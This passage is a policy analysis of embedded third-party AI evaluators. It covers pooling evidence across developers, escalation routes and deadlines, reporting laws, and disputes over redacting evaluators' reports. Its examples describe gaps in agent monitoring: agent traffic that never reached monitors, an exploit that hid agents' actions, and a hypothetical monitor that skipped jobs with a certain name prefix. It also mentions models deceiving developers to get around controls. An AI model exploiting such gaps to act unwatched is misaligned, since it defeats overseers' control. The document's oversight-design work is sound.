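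The effect of such a ban depends on whether it applies to individuals or to organisations. METR, for example, has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the ban covered individuals, METR would need a separate team for each company, which would be hard for an organisation of its size but possible. If the ban covered organisations, METR would have to stop working with one of the two. The few organisations with the right skills could then cover fewer developers between them, and nobody would see inside more than one company.

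METR's work has already shown the value of seeing inside more than one company. Its tests at Anthropic and its joint exercise with Redwood Research at OpenAI both found agent traffic that never reached the monitors. At a third company, an evaluator who knew of both cases would first check what share of traffic reaches the monitor, then test how well the monitor assesses it.

Pooling evidence matters most when each piece is weak. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a widely used training method makes models hide their mistakes. An evaluator at one developer notices an odd result that is four times as likely if the method has this effect as if it does not. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise from 5:95 to 20:95, a probability of about 17%, and the evaluator may reasonably turn to something else. If evaluators at three developers each see such a result and share it, the odds rise by a factor of 4 × 4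 × 4 = 64, to 320:95, a probability of about 77%, whereas each evaluator would stay at 17% if they could not talk to each other.

The calculation is valid only if the three results are independent. If all three evaluators used the same faulty test, they have one piece of evidence, not three. This is a modest argument for having different organisations at different developers, as long as they can share information with each other.

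Leaving out a company's name offers limited protection while so few companies host embedded evaluators. If METR told its team at OpenAI about a fault at "another developer", OpenAI could guess which one. The home organisation should therefore wait to send a notice until the first company has fixed the fault or 30 days have passed, whichever comes first, and show that company the wording in advance. The company could ask for technical details to be removed but could not stop the notice. If other developers' agents might already be exploiting the same fault, the notice should go out at once, with only the detail the others need to check for it.

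### The escalation route

An escalation route sets out in advance who is told about a serious concern, and who is told next if the first person does not deal with it. Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's public account of its March placement at Anthropic describes no such route. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the most serious findings, but METR would have had no agreed next step if Anthropic had refused to act.

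Charnock and colleagues recommend that findings go first to a senior employee who is formally accountable for the developer's response, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. This takes a concern beyond the team whose work it criticises. That employee may still want to play the concern down, or may lack the authority to delay a product that the chief executive wants to release.

Serious or unresolved concerns would then go to the board or another oversight body. OpenAI said in 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the committee was satisfied about safety. The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no shares in the company and elect some of its directors. The trust does not run the company, so an urgent concern should go to the board, with a copy to the trust in case the board does nothing.

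The last step is to report to a government body, in exceptional cases such as a likely breach of the law or an imminent threat to safety. The evaluator would write a separate report for this body, with few redactions. Charnock and colleagues expect this step to be hard to agree on while embedding is voluntary, because it exposes the developer to legal and political risk. They don't specify what should trigger each step. The table lists some suggested triggers and deadlines.

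| Finding | First report | Answer due | If the answer is missing or inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weakness that another working safeguard covers | Team responsible, within 5 working days | 20 working days | Responsible executive |
| The same weakness for the third time in 90 days | Responsible executive, within 1 working day | Plan within 5 working days | Board committee |
| A live safeguard has failed without a backup, or the developer has broken a published safety commitment | Responsible executive, within 1 working day | Acknowledgement within 1 working day and a plan within 5 | Board committee, which has 5 working days; then government, after 2 working days' notice |
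| People may soon come to serious harm | Executive and board chair, by phone at once | 4 hours | Government; at once if waiting could cost lives |

A developer answers a finding adequately if it says who will do what by when, and how it will limit the danger until then. The home organisation decides whether an answer is adequate. If the developer disagrees, its reasons go to the next level along with the finding.

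If a recipient doesn't answer by the deadline, that should count as a refusal, and the concern should go to the next level up without anyone having to decide that the matter is bad enough. Every recipient needs a deputy. The home organisation's duty officer should track the deadlines and call the recipients, so that the on-site evaluator doesn't have to report an executive to the board and then ask the same executive for documents later that day.

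The home organisation may also hesitate, since it could lose its access. METR and Redwood Research admitted to weighing the risk of putting developers off when they edited their Hugging Face report. One safeguard is to let either of two senior people at the home organisation start an escalation, but require both to agree to stop one. This will produce some unnecessary escalations. A board that receives one every week will stop reading them, so the home organisation should review the thresholds if the board keeps finding that management had already given a good answer.

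### One finding from discovery to resolution

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at an AI developer discovers that the company's monitor does not cover agents started by an overnight scheduling program. These agents produce about 8% of the company's agent traffic. Some have permission to change software that customers use, and no other safeguard checks what they do. There is no sign that any of them has misbehaved.

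| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 (Monday) | The evaluator confirms the fault with a cleared reviewer at the home organisation and reports it to the responsible executive |
| 2 | The executive acknowledges the report |
| 8 | The executive proposes a repair in six weeks, with the agents running as before until then. The home organisation finds this inadequate and writes to the board's safety committee |
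| 15 | The committee's time runs out without a reply, because its chair is travelling. The duty officer phones the deputy chair and gives two working days' notice of a report to government |
| 16 | The committee meets and orders engineers to remove the agents' permission to change customers' software that night |
| 29 | Engineers finish a repair. The evaluator runs 100 harmless imitation attacks through the scheduler, and the monitor never receives two of them |
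| 36 | After a second repair, the monitor receives all of another 300 |
| 37 | The home organisation closes the case and tells its teams at other developers to check agents that start on a schedule |

The executive acted in good faith. Six weeks may have been an honest estimate for a proper repair, and engineers had other work. The plan was inadequate because it left the agents' permissions in place, which took one evening to remove. The last test gives 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than about one in 100 such attacks. Closing the case on day 29 just because engineers said they had finished would have been a mistake.

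The agents ran unwatched for more than two weeks after the evaluator found the fault. The developer could avoid this by agreeing beforehand that agents lose any permission to change live software as soon as someone confirms that no monitor covers them. The agents would regain it once the home organisation accepts a plan. The deadlines would then matter less, because the developer would lose more by waiting than anyone else would.

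### What the law requires and allows

If the committee in this example had refused to act, the home organisation would have needed a government office to write to. Existing laws mostly require reports from developers and contain less about evaluators.

| Law | What the developer must do | Body that could receive an evaluator's report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | California Office of Emergency Services |
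| Illinois's SB 315 | Publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year | Illinois attorney general |
| European Union's AI Act and code of practice | Report serious incidents and use independent external evaluators | European AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act | Nothing yet, as it is still a bill in Congress | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the meantime |

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The act also requires the office to accept reports from members of the public, so an evaluator could use the same channel. California exempts these reports from its public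 records law, which makes it safer to include confidential details. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months by default. An evaluator who has seen a summary could check it against what the company's risk assessors concluded.

The act defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Most of its categories require someone to have suffered harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The scheduling fault would probably not qualify, since no agent had exploited it. The developer would then have no duty to report it, and the Office of Emergency Services would have no clear duty to act if the evaluator reported it.

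Illinois relies on a yearly audit under SB 315, which, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, checks whether a large developer complies with the law's section on safety frameworks. The audit could reveal a broken promise about monitoring if the promise is in the developer's framework. An embedded evaluator is not the auditor unless the developer hires it as one, but it could still report a breach it saw to the attorney general, the state's chief law officer.

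The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission. Companies that have signed the code of practice must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. They must also give the AI Office any available reports from the independent evaluators who tested a model, so evaluators' findings can reach the regulator through the developer. People who work with a developer and suspect a breach of the act can report it to the AI Office online. Of the four bodies in the table, the AI Office has the strongest powers over a model itself, since it can demand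 information, order a developer to reduce a risk and impose fines.

No federal body in the United States can order a developer to act when an evaluator reports an unmonitored agent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models itself, so its staff would understand the finding better than those at most agencies, but it works with developers by agreement and cannot compel them. The FRONTIER Act could change this if Congress passes it. An evaluator who finds a criminal break-in can report it to the FBI. The law also protects some employees who go to the authorities on their own initiative.

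Until a law permits evaluators to report a dangerous weakness before it causes harm, their contracts have to. Some developers' contracts already bar evaluation firms from publishing confidential information without consent, according to Reuters, and an evaluator might fear being sued for a private report to an agency as well. The contract should name the agencies and state that reporting to them through the agreed route is not a breach. This is especially important for models that are never released to the public. Transluce is not allowed to publish its results on OpenAI's internal-only models, thezvi reports, so if one had a serious problem, a private report to government would be the only way for anyone outside the company to learn of it.

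The home organisation should also find out in advance who at each agency will respond to a report. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare website went to an address for public tips and sat unread for a day and a half. Having a named contact and a direct number at each agency would prevent that, as would a test call twice a year to check that the contact still works there and can store a report securely.

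## Publishing findings and limiting redactions

A private report to a government may get a dangerous fault repaired. But legislators, customers and investors also make decisions about AI developers, and they can use only what the evaluator publishes. How much they learn depends on how much detail the contract allows and who decides the final text.

### Four levels of disclosure

Charnock and colleagues list four levels of disclosure that a developer and an evaluator could agree on. The table compares each level's benefits for readers with its possible downsides for the developer.

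| Level | What a reader can verify | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, not even that a review took place | Very little unless someone leaks the findings |
| A statement that a review took place | That the named evaluator did some work there | Very little, and it may gain credit for a review that went badly |
| A summary | Whether the conclusions fit other public evidence | Embarrassment and questions from regulators |
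| A detailed report | Whether the methods and evidence support the conclusions | Exposed trade secrets, help for attackers, and lawsuits |

A statement saying only that a review took place can leave readers worse informed than no statement, because the developer can cite the review as a sign of safety whatever it found. If the developer could see the findings before choosing how much to publish, it would publish good results in detail and reduce bad ones to such a statement. The contract should therefore fix the level of detail before the review begins.

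METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks and, according to CNA, agreed to publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report. Readers learned that OpenAI's agents could have used one exploit to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. Without the full report, they cannot retrace the tests and have to trust the evaluators' judgement of how serious the flaws were.

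The more detail a report gives, the less its readers have to take on trust. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), explains that readers need to judge whether a test measures what the evaluator claims and whether its conditions resemble real use. For example, knowing that a monitor caught 90% of planted attacks means little if the report leaves out who designed the attacks and how hard they were to spot.

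Some of the same details would help an attacker. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a discussion in which evaluation experts left open how much to share, because openness about methods can make a dangerous ability easier to reproduce. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* offers a compromise for tests of biological knowledge, in which evaluators would publish one example question and remove only the hazardous part, such as the name of the virus. Readers could still see what kind of question the model had to answer.

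Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluator issue a detailed report at least every quarter, including any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. The developer would then state in its own published report which recommendations it will adopt and how. Readers could compare those promises with the evaluator's next report, which would not be possible with a single review.

### The October dispute

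In September 2026 Amodei said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Editorial control is the right to decide what a report says and whether to publish it. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October the companies were still seeking strict editorial control. By 8 October, according to one of them, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

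Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learned how its models work and built a relationship with the company. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether the company had made major redactions.

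Neither reply contradicts much of what Reuters reported. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI described what it was seeking when it replied, which may differ from what it sought on 5 October. The sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot determine how much either company asked for.

Approval rights already existed in October 2025, when METR published a summary of its advice on OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI had tested whether a malicious user could retrain the model to cross OpenAI's thresholds for dangerous abilities, and METR made 17 recommendations. METR (2025) disclosed at the top of the summary that a nondisclosure agreement had required it to submit the post to OpenAI for review and approval. Readers can therefore see that OpenAI could have blocked criticism, but they cannot tell whether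 it did.

The evaluators' open letter of 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, had already rejected this kind of arrangement. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, want evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access to the company and be safe from retaliation. The letter's rules on payment and other business with developers serve the same purpose.

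### Terms agreed since

A week after the talks shifted, Anthropic announced terms for METR that come close to Amodei's promise. According to Reuters, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. The company can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the withheld information. The table compares this arrangement with earlier and later ones.

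| Arrangement | Developer's power over the text | What evaluators may say about removals |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, 2025 | Approves the post | METR disclosed the approval requirement |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Can remove nonpublic information about itself | METR notes removals it considers highly relevant |
| Hugging Face report, August 2026 | Can remove nearly all nonpublic information | Descriptions agreed with OpenAI, plus a general statement |
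| Test of OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | Can remove sensitive information from a broad summary | Evaluators cannot disclose removals independently |
| Anthropic's lowest tier | Approves publication | No public right to challenge reported |
| Anthropic's middle and highest tiers | Can require redactions but not block publication | Evaluators can challenge removals publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November 2026 | Can request removal of confidential information | Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions |

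Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio, which is in its lowest tier, more access and freer publication rights after the current review. SecureBio therefore has an incentive to please Anthropic during that review, which Anthropic must approve. This problem may not go away with time, but Anthropic could reduce it by setting the conditions for moving to a higher tier in advance, such as two reviews without a leak of confidential information.

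Apollo Research will publish two reports on OpenAI, each covering its methods, conclusions and limitations. Its terms, quoted by thezvi, do not allow OpenAI to seek a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Anthropic did much the same when it redacted METR's October assessment of the company's research. On paper, evaluators now have considerable freedom to state their conclusions but much less freedom to show why they reached them.

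A developer can also limit a report by withholding information from the evaluator. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risk or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with employees who contact it but are not on an approved list. OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

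A report may therefore contain no redactions because the evaluator never saw the sensitive material. Apollo's right to list the questions it could not assess guards against this. Several evaluation organisations have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, under which they answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio disclosed in its answers that it had narrowed its tests of GPT-6 Astra, according to NPR. Readers who know the tests were narrowed will be less reassured by what SecureBio did not find.

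The negotiations have not stopped evaluators from publishing since the dispute. By 5 November, METR had published the summary of its tests at OpenAI and reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. However, the publication dates do not show how much the developers influenced the text.

### How terms shaped two reports

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR and Redwood Research could describe the general scope and terms of their Hugging Face investigation, but it could remove any other nonpublic information from their report. Most of the removals that Wijk and colleagues mark are small. Their private report to OpenAI had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public report to 30. The team paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of one agent's name.

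The investigators worked with OpenAI to find wording that described each removal. Because a disagreement could have left an important removal unmarked, they also stated on the first page that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let the team describe it, the team could not honestly have printed that statement, and readers would have known from its absence that something was missing.

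No such statement covers changes in presentation. The investigators edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and readers cannot see where. Moving a finding from the first page to an appendix removes no information, but fewer people will read the finding. Publishing the developer's comments, with any secrets removed, would let readers judge whether the edits made the report clearer or gentler.

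The team admits in a footnote that it weighed the risk of deterring developers when it edited the report, and explains that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies.

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, had gone further in limiting developers' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could not veto the report, but each company first received a private report and decided which nonpublic information METR could disclose. A week before publication, METR sent all four a draft to notify them, and made only minor corrections and additions in response.

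METR also let each company leave the project silently at any time before the company approved the use of its nonpublic information. A company with alarming results could have avoided bad publicity by leaving, and readers would not have learned why. The companies that stayed could remove or anonymise information about themselves. METR noted a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

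METR stood by the report's conclusions but acknowledged that its relationships with the companies influenced both the silent exit and its high bar for challenging redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but comparisons would help customers or legislators decide which developer needs more scrutiny.

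These admissions make the two reports easier to interpret. The pressure METR describes discourages criticism, so a criticism that was published anyway deserves more weight than the absence of one. An evaluator can also acknowledge this pressure in print and still get access, as Anthropic showed when it let in METR's six-person team after both reports appeared.

### Public nuclear reports and private bank reports

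Government regulators also have to decide how much of their inspectors' findings to publish, and American practice varies by industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes most of its plant inspection reports on its website, but withholds security details that could help an attacker. Bank examiners' reports and ratings are confidential. They belong to the regulator, and a bank generally may not disclose them without permission. Bank regulators usually publish formal enforcement orders, but not the examinations that led to them.

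Bank regulators defend this secrecy by arguing that news of a poor rating could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, which can destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived. They also argue that secrecy should make bankers more candid. A federal appeals court accepted this second argument in 1992, reasoning that bank supervision is a continuing exchange that depends on good communication between the bank and its regulator.

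The argument about depositors applies poorly to AI developers. Bad publicity may drive away a developer's customers or lower its value before a share sale, but customers cannot demand back the money it has already spent on computers. The argument about candour is more relevant, but there is little evidence for it.

JPMorgan left a failing portfolio out of its reports to bank examiners, whose examinations are confidential, and FirstEnergy was dishonest about its Davis-Besse nuclear plant even though inspection reports were public. These two cases don't show which system makes companies more candid overall, because nobody knows how many problems companies in either industry volunteered. A fair test would compare similar companies under different publication rules, but banking and nuclear power differ in too many other ways.

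Aviation offers better evidence, though it concerns individuals. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, which was poorly placed to collect them itself because it can punish pilots. NASA has received more than two million reports. It removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a public, searchable database. Pilots who report an unintentional violation in time can also generally avoid a penalty, so confidentiality is not the only reason to report. Still, the programme publishes much of what people report while protecting those who report it.

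Secrecy also does harm when a company does not act on what its overseers tell it. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as its peers. Most outsiders learned this only when the Federal Reserve published its review the following month. Earlier publication might have forced the bank's managers to act, or it might have started the run on deposits sooner. An AI developer does not face the danger of a run in the same form, so it has a weaker case for keeping unresolved findings secret.

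In the disclosure model, when an overseer knows that proof exists, a developer whose cost of disclosure is *c* hides every result below 2*c* on a safety scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the cost is 0.02 if the evaluator keeps the result confidential and 0.1 if the evaluator publishes everything. The developer would hide the worst 4% of results in the first case and the worst 20% in the second. If the evaluator publishes the finding but leaves out the trade secret, the cost might be 0.05, and the developer would hide the worst 10%. These costs are invented. They suggest that narrow redactions can recover some of the candour lost through publication, but not all of it, because the published finding would still embarrass the developer.

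The model leaves out two benefits of publication. A developer that expects readers to learn about a fault has more reason to prevent it, and outsiders may notice when a published claim conflicts with something they know. An evaluator with good access also depends less on the developer's candour, because it can find some bad results on its own.

### One finding under two rules

In an invented example, an evaluator writes this paragraph about an AI developer:

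> Agents trained with staggered replay can work for up to 60 hours without recording their reasoning in readable form. The monitor skips every job whose name begins with "batch-", and from 3 March to 14 April it missed 31% of these agents' actions. Staff reported the fault on 6 March. The head of research postponed the repair for more than five weeks to avoid delaying a product.

Under a narrow rule, the developer can remove only words that would reveal a trade secret, create a security risk or expose someone's personal data, and it has to give a reason for each removal. It can remove "staggered replay", which is the name of a secret training method, and the job name, which would tell an attacker how to avoid the monitor. It can't remove the postponement just because it is embarrassing.

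| Original words | Developer's objection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "staggered replay" | Rivals could learn which method it uses | Replaced with "a new method" |
| "up to 60 hours" | Rivals could infer how capable the agents are | Replaced with "more than a day" and marked as material |
| "whose name begins with 'batch-'" | An attacker could use the same name | Removed until the evaluator has tested the repair |
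| "31%" | The monitor looks weak | Stays |
| The postponed repair | The company looks careless | Stays |

The evaluator then publishes this version:

> Agents trained with [a new method] can work for [more than a day]* without recording their reasoning in readable form. The monitor skipped [some jobs], and from 3 March to 14 April it missed 31% of these agents' actions. Staff reported the fault on 6 March. The head of research postponed the repair for more than five weeks to avoid delaying a product.
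>
> *This is a material redaction. The developer removed the exact duration to protect a trade secret, and that duration makes the risk more serious than this wording suggests.

A redaction is material if it changes how well a reader can judge the conclusions. Removing the method's name is not material, because readers need to know only what the method does to monitoring. Removing the exact time is material, because an agent that works unseen for 60 hours can do more damage than one that works unseen for 25. Reuters' sources describe real disputes of this kind, over information that developers consider crucial to their business and evaluators need to explain a risk. The developer may complain that readers can infer something about the number from the note. That is a reasonable condition for removing the number, because readers would otherwise underestimate the risk.

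If the developer had a veto, it could block the whole paragraph without giving a reason. More likely, the two sides would settle on something like this:

> The evaluator identified ways to improve the coverage of agent monitoring, and the developer has addressed them.

That sentence may be true, but a reader could not tell from it whether the problem was a missed comma in a log or six weeks of failed monitoring. An evaluator who expected a veto might write this vaguely from the start, and then there would be no deletion for anyone to discover.

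A veto also makes favorable reports less believable. Suppose one review in four finds a serious fault, and developers use a veto to get half of those findings rewritten as minor criticism. Out of every 1,000 reviews, 750 find only minor faults and 125 have a serious fault disguised as a minor one. A reader who sees only minor criticism should then assume a 14% chance (125 ÷ 875) that it hides a serious fault. Careful developers fall under that suspicion too, so they have their own reason to give up the veto.

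### Disagreements over redactions

Even under a narrow rule, a developer could call the 31% a trade secret because it reveals something about how the monitor works, or take three months to review a draft. METR proposed in October that developers allow timely publication and openness about redactions. It gave one week's notice before publishing the Frontier Risk Report, and one week could be the standard deadline for routine reports. Within that week, the developer would have to identify the exact words it wanted to remove and give a reason for each removal. The evaluator could publish anything the developer had not objected to.

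A reader who has seen the full text could help settle the remaining questions. METR already does something similar for Anthropic's risk reports about itself. In March 2026, METR read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) assessed the redactions on several criteria, including how much they covered and whether the public reasons for them were sound. For a later review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR used a version with five passages that the public version left out. METR's opinion of the removals is more useful to readers than the count, since removing one figure can matter more than removing five paragraphs.

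Because METR could not be neutral in its own disputes with Anthropic, another evaluator with a confidentiality agreement could act as referee, provided it did not depend on Anthropic for promotion to a higher tier. The referee would read the disputed words and publish a short opinion on whether the rule allowed the removal. If Anthropic ignored the opinion, readers would at least know that an independent evaluator had disagreed.

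Evaluators also need a right to respond after publication. METR (2026) describes an internal policy that allows staff to comment on a developer using only public information. They may point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but should avoid sweeping statements that could reveal what they have seen, except in official communications. This protects confidential information, but if a developer misrepresents a review, the staff who know better may be unable to explain what is wrong. The contract should let the evaluator publish a correction within two working days, using only the redacted material the correction requires.
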